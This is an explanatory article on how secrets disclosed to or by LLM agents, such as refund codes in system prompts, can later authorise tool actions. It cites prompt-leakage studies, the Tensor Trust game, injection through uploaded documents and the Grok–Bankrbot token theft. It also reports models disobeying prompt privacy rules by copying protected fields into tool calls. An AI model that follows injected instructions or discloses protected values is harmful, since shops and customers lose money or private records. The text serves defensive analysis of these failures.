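# How a secret disclosed in one step can authorise a later tool action in an LLM agent

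## Agents, tool calls and secrets that work like passwords

An LLM agent is a large language model that can call tools, together with the software that runs those calls. The tools are ordinary functions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature, lists healthcare, finance and customer service among the fields that now use such agents.

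Before an agent acts, the system has to determine whether the requester is authorised. Often the model does this by checking the text it reads for a sign of permission, such as a code, a job title or a name on a list of approved recipients. This works only if people without permission cannot produce the sign. If an earlier step has disclosed it, someone without permission can repeat it in a later message, or have the model fill it in, and obtain a refund, transfer or file they are not entitled to. Telephone support lines and time-shared computers had the same weakness long before language models, and much of the vocabulary for it predates LLM agents.

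### How an agent runs

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent, and a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The runtime, which is the software around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. The context holds the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it might request a lookup with the order number as the argument. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*. The runtime performs the lookup, adds the result to the context and queries the model again, repeating this process until the model stops requesting tools.

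The model receives a description of each tool and, later, the tool's result, but not the tool's code. A customer's messages therefore cannot change a check that a programmer writes into the refund function. If the shop writes the check into the system prompt instead, the model has to interpret it like any other text it receives.

How long a value stays in the context depends on the runtime. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), each query that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends to the model repeats the whole previous query and adds the newest items at the end. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and when the user writes again, the runtime sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new message. Codex replaces the text with a shorter version only when the text grows too long. In an early implementation, this version was a summary written by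 the model. If the refund agent works the same way, an internal note returned by the order lookup is still in the context when the customer's next message arrives.

Some of what the runtime holds never enters the model's context. Codex sends its queries with an Authorization header, a field of the web request that is separate from the prompt. The model never reads the key in that header, so it cannot repeat it. Credential brokers do the same for the credentials that tools need. Codex also adds a message to the context describing its sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and as Bolin notes, tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. When the context includes a sentence about permissions, the model therefore cannot tell from the sentence alone whether any software enforces the limit it describes.

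### Why no part of the context is secret or authoritative

Every item in a Codex prompt has a type, a role and content. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the content, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. None of these fields marks an item as secret. If the shop writes a supervisor's code into the system prompt, the code gets the highest weight, but the model can still output it as easily as the returns address. The shop may add an instruction never to reveal the code, but that protects the code only if the model obeys it.

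Authority is somewhat more reliable, because roles do affect the model's behaviour. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how providers train models to prioritise instructions from higher roles and reject conflicting ones from lower roles. Ordinary training data reinforce this, because the model in them nearly always obeys the system prompt. But this is a learned tendency and can fail.

Much of an agent's context comes from strangers, and it may contain prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which input to a web form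 runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a short unit of text) from the tokens before it, and David C sees no place in that process for a similar guarantee.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that neither a token's position nor the special markers around a message reliably show who wrote it. Position shows only where the token is, and an outsider can forge the markers because they belong to the same vocabulary as the message. Correct role labels are not enough either. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its role label. Across 1,000 attempts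 to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

One early exception is ASIDE, a design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the model's first layer onwards. An outsider cannot reproduce that difference by writing text in a document, but the design does nothing to keep a code confidential. For models as companies usually deploy them, the sensible view seems to be that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) concludes that any guarantee about where a command came from has to rest on a mechanism outside the model.

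A recited code is a difficult case even for a model that resists every injection. The model has been instructed to honour a valid supervisor's code, so a customer who types one gives no instruction that conflicts with the system prompt.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical guidance on the subject, describe its purpose as establishing that a claimant is a known subscriber to the service. Authorisation determines what that person may do. A customer who has proved their identity to the shop still may have no right to a refund on somebody else's order.

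Web servers use different error codes for failed authentication and insufficient permission. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out the rules for access tokens, strings that let a program use someone's account without the account's password. If the token has expired or is otherwise invalid, the server returns code 401, and the program may fetch a new token and try again. If the token is valid but does not cover the request, the server returns 403. A code typed into a chat does not show who typed it, but the agent may treat it as proof of both the person's identity and their permission to act.

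Jones and Hardt describe bearer tokens, which can be used by anyone who has them, exactly as the rightful holder can. Passwords and the shop's supervisor code work the same way. All of these are bearer secrets, values that give authority to whoever presents them. They are secure only while no unauthorised person has seen them, so a model's context is a poor place for them because the model may repeat the text it contains.

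A permission can instead be tied to an identified caller. The shop's software could record the customer's account number at login, and the refund function could read it from that record, whatever the chat contains. When a program has to present a token to a remote server, cryptography can help tie the token to that program. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies tokens that work only with a private key. With each request, the program sends a fresh signature over the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks the signature against the key tied to the token, so someone who steals the token but not the key cannot use it.

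Binding a token to its holder stops strangers from using a stolen copy, but the holder can still send the wrong request, which matters directly for agents. Hostile code running inside the legitimate program can use the key through that program, a threat that Fett and colleagues place out of scope.

A permission can depend on valid codes, approved recipients, limits, roles, and whether a check has already taken place. Together, these values are called the policy state. The refund agent needs today's supervisor code for refunds above £200, so both the code and the £200 limit are part of its policy state. A domain constraint limits where an action may go. For example, a payment agent may send money only to suppliers on an approved list. A role constraint limits who may request an action, such as when only the account holder may change the delivery address. An approved supplier's name works like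 a password when the agent accepts the mere mention of it as evidence that a payment is in order, even though the supplier may print that name on every invoice.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to write usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so it licensed the compiler to write to files in that directory.

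The billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's licence.

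Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list would need updating whenever one was added. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources that it could not keep apart. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. If users had to supply a capability for the output file, they could not have directed output to the billing file, because they had no capability for it.

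An LLM agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's power to issue refunds and takes its arguments from whoever is writing to it. The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show the fault in isolation. A logged-in patient chats with a model that can call a function to retrieve the medical history for a given patient number. The function did not check whose number it was, so a patient who asked for another patient's history received it. The testers then added a line to the system prompt that restricted the model to the logged-in patient. The plain request now failed, but instructions hidden in an uploaded document still extracted the record. The testers fixed the fault by changing the function so that it compared the number with the login session or, more simply, read the number from the session instead of taking it from the model. The same document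 then failed to extract the record, even with the weaker system prompt back in place.

This was one home-made application with a small, older model, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it does show where the fault lies. Quarkslab calls the confused deputy an authorisation problem that programmers can fix in the tool, while David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can fix them. They disagree less than these statements suggest, because David C is describing the model, and he advises constraining its actions with ordinary software.

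### The takeover of Mat Honan's accounts

On 3 August 2012, attackers took over the Google, Twitter and Apple accounts of Mat Honan, a writer for *Wired*, without guessing any passwords. They wanted his three-character Twitter name. In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, Honan (2012) reconstructed the attack from Apple's support records, his own calls to the company and a description from one attacker, whom he had promised not to prosecute.

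His Twitter profile linked to his website, which listed his Gmail address. Google's recovery page showed enough of his backup address to reveal that he had an Apple account. The attackers got his billing address from the registration record of his web domain. To reset the Apple password by telephone, they then needed only the last four digits of a credit card on file.

The attackers got the last four card digits from Amazon. A caller who gave Honan's name, email address and billing address could add a new card number to his Amazon account. In a second call, the caller claimed to have lost access to the account and gave that number as proof of identity, and Amazon added a new email address. The attackers used a password reset sent to that address to get into the account, which displayed the last four digits of Honan's real cards. Apple accepted those digits and the billing address and issued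 a temporary password, even though the caller had failed to answer the security questions. The call to Apple came at 4:33 p.m. By 5:02 the attackers had reset the Twitter password, and around the same time they erased Honan's phone, tablet and laptop.

Amazon considered the four digits harmless enough to display, but Apple treated them as a bearer secret, so neither company could have found the flaw by looking only at its own procedure. The two calls to Amazon are closer to what can go wrong inside a single agent because they involve only one company. Amazon took a value from an unidentified caller and, on the next call, accepted the same value as evidence of who was calling. In an agent, both steps can appear a few lines apart in the same context.

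An Apple spokeswoman said that staff had not completely followed internal policies. But Apple's support line had twice told Honan that the address and the digits were all a caller needed, and *Wired* got into another account by the same method the following Monday, so an isolated lapse seems unlikely. Amazon quietly changed its policy within days, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As hacking victim's story spreads, Apple and Amazon tighten security*. IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, reported that both companies had stopped letting customers change account settings by telephone, and that Apple would require stronger proof of identity once it resumed telephone resets.

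## How a disclosed value authorises a later action, step by step

Honan's attackers used a value that one company displayed and another accepted as proof. The same thing can happen inside one system, and a refund agent with invented figures makes it possible to calculate what is at stake at each step. The shop's rule for paying a refund has three conditions:

allow = code valid AND recipient approved AND amount within limit

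The code is a six-digit number that a supervisor gives to a customer after approving a refund. The recipient must be on the shop's approved list. The amount is within the limit if the refund is at most $500 and the shop's refunds for the day total at most $2,000. The conditions are joined by AND, so a payment goes through only if all of them hold.

A disclosed code gets past the check even if ordinary software tests all three conditions without error. Many agents have weaker protection because they leave such judgements to the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) found that even a carefully specified control flow stays vulnerable when the model decides whether it applies.

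### What the code is worth before and after disclosure

Suppose the shop picks the code at random from the million numbers between 000000 and 999999, and locks the refund function after three wrong codes. An attacker who has to guess will try three different numbers. The chance that all three are wrong is

999,999/1,000,000 × 999,998/999,999 × 999,997/999,998 = 999,997/1,000,000

so the chance that one of them is right is 3 in 1,000,000. Once the attacker has read the code, the chance is 1. The lock doesn't help any more either, because the attacker never enters a wrong code.

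Before the code is disclosed, most of the protection comes from the lockout after three wrong codes. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe a short program that finds a PIN by trying every possibility in turn, even though each answer is only a yes or a no. For a six-digit code, this takes at most a million attempts, and about half a million on average. The shop must also count wrong codes across conversations. If it restarted the count in each one, 1,000 conversations would allow 3,000 different guesses and raise the chance of guessing the code to 0.3%.

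Disclosing only part of the code also makes it easier to guess. If the agent reveals the first three digits, only 1,000 codes remain possible, and three guesses have a 3 in 1,000 chance of success.

When the attacker knows the whole code, "code valid" is true whenever they want it to be, and it drops out of the rule:

allow = recipient approved AND amount within limit

Only these two conditions still protect the shop's money. An attacker who can also meet the recipient condition can take at most $2,000 a day, in four $500 refunds. Before the disclosure, the expected loss from three guesses was at most 3/1,000,000 × $2,000, or 0.6 cents.

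The $2,000 ceiling depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the software kept a separate total for each customer account, someone with ten accounts could take $20,000. If a code stayed valid for 24 hours from noon and the cap reset at midnight, one code could yield $4,000. With no daily cap, the loss would grow by $500 with every request until somebody noticed. Honest customers draw on the same $2,000, so an attacker who uses it up also blocks their refunds for the rest of the day.

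### Conditions that an outsider can meet

How much the recipient condition helps depends on who can satisfy it. Suppose the approved list is a fixed set of the shop's trade customers' bank accounts. Someone who has the code but isn't a trade customer can trigger refunds that nobody is owed, but cannot send them to their own account. The shop still loses the money, though it knows who has it and can ask for it back. The list gives much less protection if the attacker is one of the trade customers.

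Suppose the shop approves any recipient whose email address belongs to a particular domain. An outsider has to take over an existing account if only the shop's administrator can create addresses there, but anyone can register an address if the domain belongs to a public webmail service. A role is even easier to obtain when the agent relies on a claim in the conversation, because the attacker only has to type that they are a supervisor. In either of the last two cases, only the amount limit still restricts the attacker, who can have up to $2,000 a day sent to an account they control.

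*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a theft in which nobody had to learn a secret, because an outsider could raise an agent's permissions by sending it a token. The attacker sent a Bankr membership token to the crypto wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which gave Grok more permissions. The attacker then had Grok decode a message containing a hidden transfer instruction and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $150,000.

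Limits on recipient and amount can still work in such a case because they apply to the payment itself, however the attacker persuaded the agent. They also catch mistakes. The same paper describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, after the stranger asked for about $320. A $500 cap enforced in software before the transfer would have stopped both payments.

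### Reciting the code, or having the model fill it in

The attacker can pass the code test in two ways, and the shop needs different defences against them.

In one case, the requester learns the code from the agent and repeats it later. On Monday a customer asks why the shop refused an earlier refund, and the agent's explanation quotes an internal note that contains the code. On Tuesday the customer, or a friend, starts a new conversation, asks for a refund and types the code. The code matches, so the software pays the refund. A reviewer who read only one of the conversations could miss the connection, because the agent disclosed the code on Monday and the payment, made with a valid code, happened on Tuesday.

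In the other case, the requester never learns the code. The shop has written it into the system prompt, and the refund function requires it as an argument. When a customer asks for a refund without mentioning a code, the model copies the six digits from the prompt into the tool call to fill in the argument. This discloses the code only to another part of the shop's system. The software again finds a match and pays the refund, and the customer sees only a message that the refund is on its way.

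| Measure | If the customer recites the code | If the model fills in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Use a longer code | Makes guessing harder, but does nothing after disclosure | No effect |
| Search replies for the code | Blocks exact copies, but can miss hints | Finds nothing, because no reply contains it |
| Replace the code after a leak | Works until the new code leaks | No effect if the new code also enters the context |
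| Let each code work only once | Limits each disclosed code to one refund of up to $500 | Limits each code in the context to one refund |
| Read the code from the customer's message, not from the model's tool call | No effect | Stops it |
| Keep the code out of the context | Stops the agent disclosing it, though the code can leak elsewhere | Stops it |

An attacker who obtains a single-use code can still choose the amount and any approved recipient, unless the shop ties the supervisor's approval to one exact request.

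Both routes differ from plain data theft. When an agent reveals a patient's medical history, the harm occurs as soon as the wrong person reads it and can't be undone. A refund code is valuable only for the payments it unlocks, so the shop can prevent a loss by cancelling a leaked code before anyone uses it. Otherwise, the loss depends on any other limits on refunds. When the model fills in the code itself, the shop loses money even though nobody has stolen any data.

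A test that checks only for leaked secrets will therefore miss some of these failures. *APort Vault* (2026) tested a payment agent against 4,371 human attacks and measured whether money moved to a recipient that the policy did not permit. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) scores disclosure control and capability authorization separately, and the two scores can rank models differently. Gemma 4 31B scores 99.3 for disclosure control and 81.1 for capability authorization, while Grok 4.20 scores 68.5 and 94.2. A shop that chose a model by its disclosure control score could get one that is worse at refusing unauthorised actions.

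### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game, created to study prompt injection, in which players extracted secret codes from prompts and then used them. Each player protected an account in a simulated bank by writing instructions that were supposed to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo output "access granted" only when someone entered the player's secret access code. Other players could send text to the account but could not see the instructions or the code. If the model output "access granted", the sender took part of the account's balance.

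Many players wrote the access code into their instructions, just as the shop put its refund code in the system prompt. This encouraged attackers to extract the instructions and then enter the code.

Toyer and colleagues used this sequence to search their records of 126,808 attacks. They counted an attack as a potential extraction if the model printed the code exactly, or if the attacker entered the code straight afterwards. The second criterion includes cases where the model only hinted at the code, which a search of its replies would miss. They found 2,326 potential extraction attacks. They separately treated hijacking attacks, which produce "access granted" without using the code.

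A few players entered a phrase that referred to the correct code instead of the code itself. This only partly resembles having the model fill in the code, because the model accepted the description and did not have to copy any digits. Automatic clustering put 51 of 3,912 sampled successful attacks in this group, but the clustering was imprecise, and the researchers call its counts very rough estimates.

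Leaving the check to the model also meant that it sometimes rejected the right code, which a software comparison would have accepted the first time. The model's output varied slightly between runs, so players who had extracted the code sometimes had to enter it several times or rephrase it before they got in.

The game had no tools and no real money, and its model is long out of date, so it shows that the sequence works but not how often it would succeed against a current agent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, without extra training, Llama 3.1, a later open model from Meta, withstood only 25.8% of the game's hijacking attacks and 16.7% of its extraction attacks.

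Newer models have improved a lot. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On Gandalf, another game in which players try to get a password out of a model, OpenAI reports scores between 0.98 and 1.00 both before and after training.

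Scores on password games probably understate the risk to an agent, because an agent reads much more than its user's messages. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an article in TechRepublic, reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded, but attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Also, even a model that never reveals the refund code cannot protect the shop from a customer who found the code in a supervisor's email.

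### How a loss of confidentiality becomes a loss of integrity

Confidentiality concerns who can read a value, and integrity concerns who can influence it. The agent breaks confidentiality when it reveals the refund code, and an outsider who then uses the code to trigger a refund breaks integrity by influencing a payment without authority. Computer scientists who study information flow (how data in one part of a program affects data in another) have worked out conditions that connect confidentiality and integrity.

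Their basic rule is noninterference, which forbids secret data from affecting public data at all. No useful code check can satisfy it, because when the shop's software rejects a code, the customer learns that one of the million possible numbers is not the secret. Practical systems therefore permit declassification, the deliberate release of selected information from a protected value, but an attacker may be able to influence that release.

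Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to rule this out. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, explains that a system may release information, but attackers must not be able to affect what it releases or whether it releases anything. Its example is a program that copies a secret, z, into a public variable if another variable, x, is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases a secret, and one who can replace z with another secret controls which secret it releases. If attackers can do neither, the declassification is robust, and they learn nothing by interfering with the program that they could not have learned by watching it.

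Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, state the condition by comparing four runs of a program, which combine two secrets with two attacker inputs. Write t₁₂ for the run with the first secret and the second input, and ≈ for "looks the same to the public". Declassification is robust if

t₁₁ ≈ t₂₁ implies t₁₂ ≈ t₂₂

If one attack does not let the public tell the two secrets apart, no other attack does either. The full definition excludes inept attacks, which reveal less than the program was meant to release.

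The refund agent fails this test. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the agent, one with the code 482913 and one with 170562. Both give the same answer to a customer who asks about opening hours, but each quotes its own code to a customer who asks about a refused refund. The customer's choice of question determines whether the code is disclosed, so the declassification is not robust. Showing this takes a run for each of the four combinations of code and question, so someone testing an agent should vary the planted code as well as the messages.

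Strictly applied, robust declassification would also forbid the code check, because the customer chooses which number to try and so influences what the answer reveals about the code. Myers and colleagues relax the condition by adding endorsement, an explicit step at which a program starts treating untrusted data as trusted. In a code check, the program endorses the customer's guess before comparing it with the real code.

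Cecchetti and colleagues show that unrestricted endorsement creates a new weakness. Their example is a password checker that receives a guess, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and releases the result. Existing type systems, which look for forbidden flows before a program runs, accepted both the checker and a faulty program that passed it the stored password as the guess, which let someone log in without knowing the password. The refund agent makes the same mistake when the model copies the code from its context into the tool call.

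The remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse information only if the people who supplied it could have read it. A correct guess is evidence of permission only if the guesser had to know the password to make it. In the repaired password checker, the guess is labelled as readable by the guesser. Passing the stored password as the guess would then make a secret readable by the guesser, so the type system rejects any program that does this.

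Another of their examples shows that an attacker need not copy the secret exactly. Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. In a badly designed system, Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without ever seeing her bid, and he always wins at the lowest possible price. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it. A refund agent with a confidential $500 limit has a similar weakness, since a customer can ask for the largest refund the rules allow and receive exactly $500.

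Cecchetti and colleagues can guarantee robust declassification only for programs that never endorse anything, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify anything. Checking a code that someone has entered involves both endorsement and declassification, so they combine the two conditions into nonmalleable information flow, which also covers programs that mix the two operations. They prove that their small programming language enforces this combined condition in every program that type-checks.

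In the refund example, the conditions fail at different points depending on who supplies the code. If the model fills it in, the failure comes at the payment, because the software endorses digits that the customer could not read. If the customer recites the code on Tuesday, that endorsement is transparent because they can read what they type. In that case the failure came on Monday, when the customer's question drew out the code, and examining Tuesday's payment alone would not reveal it.

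Neither condition rules out every bad release. If the shop printed the code on every receipt, the declassification would count as robust because no attacker had influenced the disclosure, yet the code would prove nothing about who held it. Myers and colleagues accept that robustness is not a complete test of whether a release is secure.

### Applying these conditions to an agent

A language model makes it harder to track influence, because any word in the context may affect any word of the output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) handles this in a small programming language for agents by labelling values as secret or untrusted where necessary. A conversation carries the combined labels of every message sent to the model, and so do the model's replies.

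Under this rule, a refund code in the system prompt makes every reply secret, including one about opening hours. The shop would have to declassify each reply before a customer could read it. Because the customer's messages shape the replies, those declassifications would generally not be robust. The shop can satisfy the rule most simply by keeping the code out of any conversation that the customer can influence.

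Garby and colleagues also allow endorsement, and prove that it cannot be used to leak secrets. It can still let an attacker influence actions, so they suggest restricting it. One restriction is to accept only values from a fixed list. Choosing from a list of n values conveys at most log₂ n bits, so an attacker facing eight approved payees controls at most three bits. The attacker can pick one of the eight but cannot add a ninth, so a fixed list prevents redirection to an unapproved payee.

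An arbitrary account number has no such bound. Garby and colleagues' banking agent sometimes has to take one from an untrusted file, for example when the user asks it to pay a bill. They argue that the payment is legitimate because the user chose to trust that file, and the program only records that decision. This argument would not apply to the refund shop, where the authority of the person making the request is in doubt.

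The agent resisted the attack in 1,294 of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. This result does not cover a customer who types in a valid code, because that involves no injection.

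## Where agents disclose codes, rules and credentials

A customer who recites a refund code often learned it from the agent itself. The agent can also disclose details of its policy without printing a code. If it mentions the $500 limit when refusing a refund, the customer learns what to ask for next time. If it completes a refund, the customer learns that the recipient is on the approved list.

The table lists eight places where the refund agent can disclose such values.

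| Route | What enters | What comes out | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Codes, limits and rules that the shop writes there | The exact text, or a paraphrase of it | Anyone who can chat with the agent |
| Transaction history | Past refunds, their recipients and staff notes | Approved recipients, amounts that passed, sometimes a code | Everyone who uses the account |
| Tool results | A whole record or file, when the task needs one field | Values the task did not need | The model at first, then anyone who reads its later replies |
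| Denial messages | The outcome of each check | The condition that failed | Whoever made the request |
| Lookup tools | A name or number to test | Yes or no | Whoever asked |
| Tool-call arguments | Values from anywhere in the context | A completed field | The tool's operator, but often not the customer |
| Shared memory | Notes and results from one agent | The same values in later tasks | Every agent that can read the memory |
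| Messages between agents | A subtask and its background | Often far more background than the subtask needs | The receiving agent and whoever keeps the logs |

### The system prompt

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines system-prompt leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of protected instructions from a model's outputs. The reconstruction may be exact, nearly exact or the same only in meaning, and may take one or more queries. A paraphrase is enough to disclose a rule, such as one requiring a supervisor's approval for larger refunds, but a six-digit code must be reproduced exactly.

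Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how many current models can be made to reveal an exact code. They used the 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code by sending ordinary user messages. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. The test software hid the code from the attacking agent, so the agent could not carry it from one model to the next.

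The attacker obtained the code from 296 models, or 82% of the list. Another 50 did not disclose it, and 17 could not be tested because they were unavailable or could not take part in a text conversation. Excluding those 17, the share is 86%.

These figures count models that revealed the code at least once, so they don't show how often any one model would fail. The attacker also kept working on models that had resisted, and in one unattended stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent obtained the code from 59 more of them. The 50 remaining models withstood the attempts made on them, but they might not withstand others.

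The catalogue includes many cheap or specialised models, such as ones tuned for role-play, so its average is a poor guide to the strongest models. Better-known models failed too, including Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system prompt also gave no purpose for the code. A model might be less likely to disclose a string if the prompt described it as a payment credential, but Serpa and colleagues did not test this.

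*Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models it examined, including OpenAI's o1. For most of them, it scores how closely the prompts extracted by different methods agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a known code, because a model could invent similar instructions more than once.

Both studies tested models rather than the finished applications that customers use. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each query ten times. If they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies had consistent content and two reviewers agreed.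 By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, and the rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

Every leaked prompt contained operating rules, but only 1.6% of the leaking applications (about 17) exposed access secrets, such as the keys that let a program use a paid service. Another 5.1% exposed details of their workflows, including how they called their tools. One popular travel planner kept its key for the mapping service Amap in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used Amap on the developer's account.

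About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt, which shows that many developers relied on an instruction that failed. The figure doesn't measure how much such instructions help, because it leaves out the applications that did not leak. Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to store secrets in system prompts, as does OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance.

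### Order histories and tool results

A history of past transactions can reveal the rules used to approve them. If the refund agent lists earlier refunds, the customer learns which recipients passed the check. A past refund of $480 also shows that the limit was at least $480 when the shop paid it. When several people share an account, such as the staff of a trade customer, each can ask about refunds that a colleague arranged.

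Staff notes are riskier because employees write them for one another. The note that revealed the supervisor's code on Monday was accurate and relevant to the customer's question, so quoting it was an ordinary way for the model to answer.

Tool results often contain data that nobody asked for. For example, a customer might ask for a delivery date, and the lookup function might return the entire order record, including a supervisor's note, the payment details and the customer's address. All of this enters the context, and any later reply or tool call can include it.

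Agents can also disclose secrets they read in files. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a production configuration file while looking for a bug. The file contains a secret key unrelated to the bug. Once the agent has read the file, the key can reappear in a summary, a log or generated code.

### Refusals and lookups

Suppose the refund function checks the amount first, then the recipient and finally the code, and its refusal names the first condition that failed. A customer who enters an unapproved recipient gets one of two answers. "Amount too high" means that the request exceeded the limit, and "recipient not approved" means that it didn't. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000, ten such answers can identify it, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish

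2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities

None of the ten requests reaches the code check, so they never trigger the lockout that follows three wrong codes. If the function said only "refund refused", every request would get the same reply and reveal nothing about the limit.

Naming the failed condition also lets someone guess the recipient and the code separately. With 50 possible recipients, one of them approved, and a million possible codes, an unexplained refusal leaves up to 50 million combinations to try. If refusals identify the failed condition, finding the recipient takes at most 50 attempts and finding the code at most a million. The lockout still limits guesses at the code, but it limits guesses at the recipient only if the shop counts every refused request.

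If a refusal isn't explained, an honest customer who mistyped an account number can't tell what to correct. But if the refund function sends the model a detailed reason, the model may pass it on to the customer even when the shop wanted a vague reply.

A customer can use a lookup tool to confirm a guess without trying to move money. The shop might give its agent a function that checks whether a business is an approved recipient, so that the agent can answer genuine questions. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but the customer chooses which name to check. With a directory of 200 local businesses, the customer could sort them all into approved and unapproved by asking 200 questions, and the refund function would record no failed attempts.

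The same concern applies to a code in the system prompt. Serpa and colleagues told the models not to reveal the code and not to confirm or deny guesses. Even so, they report that one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaved in a way that might let an outsider test guesses.

An agent's policy state can become known even when the agent discloses no text. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed this by inferring an agent's approval setting from outside.

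### Tool-call arguments and web forms

When the model puts a refund code in a tool call, whoever runs the tool receives the code. If an outside payment company runs the refund function, its logs may hold the shop's code.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models copy protected values into ordinary tool calls. The researchers gave five models an invented customer profile and asked for a tool call containing background for a neutral product offer. The profile listed the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which the experiment's policy allowed the models to send. In most sessions, the task material also included an untrusted note that asked for these fields or claimed they were compulsory. Each model had 24 sessions, one for each combination of six levels of this pressure and four versions of the privacy rule.

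In 60 of the 120 sessions, the model's arguments contained at least one of the four protected values in the profile. The average in those sessions was 3.25 values.

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions that copied a protected value |
|---|---|
| No visible rule | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| General instruction to send as little data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Ban on sending the four fields without authorisation | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
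| Same ban, tied to purpose and destination and ranked above any note | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

In the first row, nothing in the models' input indicated that the policy prohibited the fields. Across the other rows, the models broke a rule in the prompt in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models copied no protected values, but the three Claude models still copied them in 8 of 18 sessions. A shop therefore can't assume that wording that works with one model will work with another.

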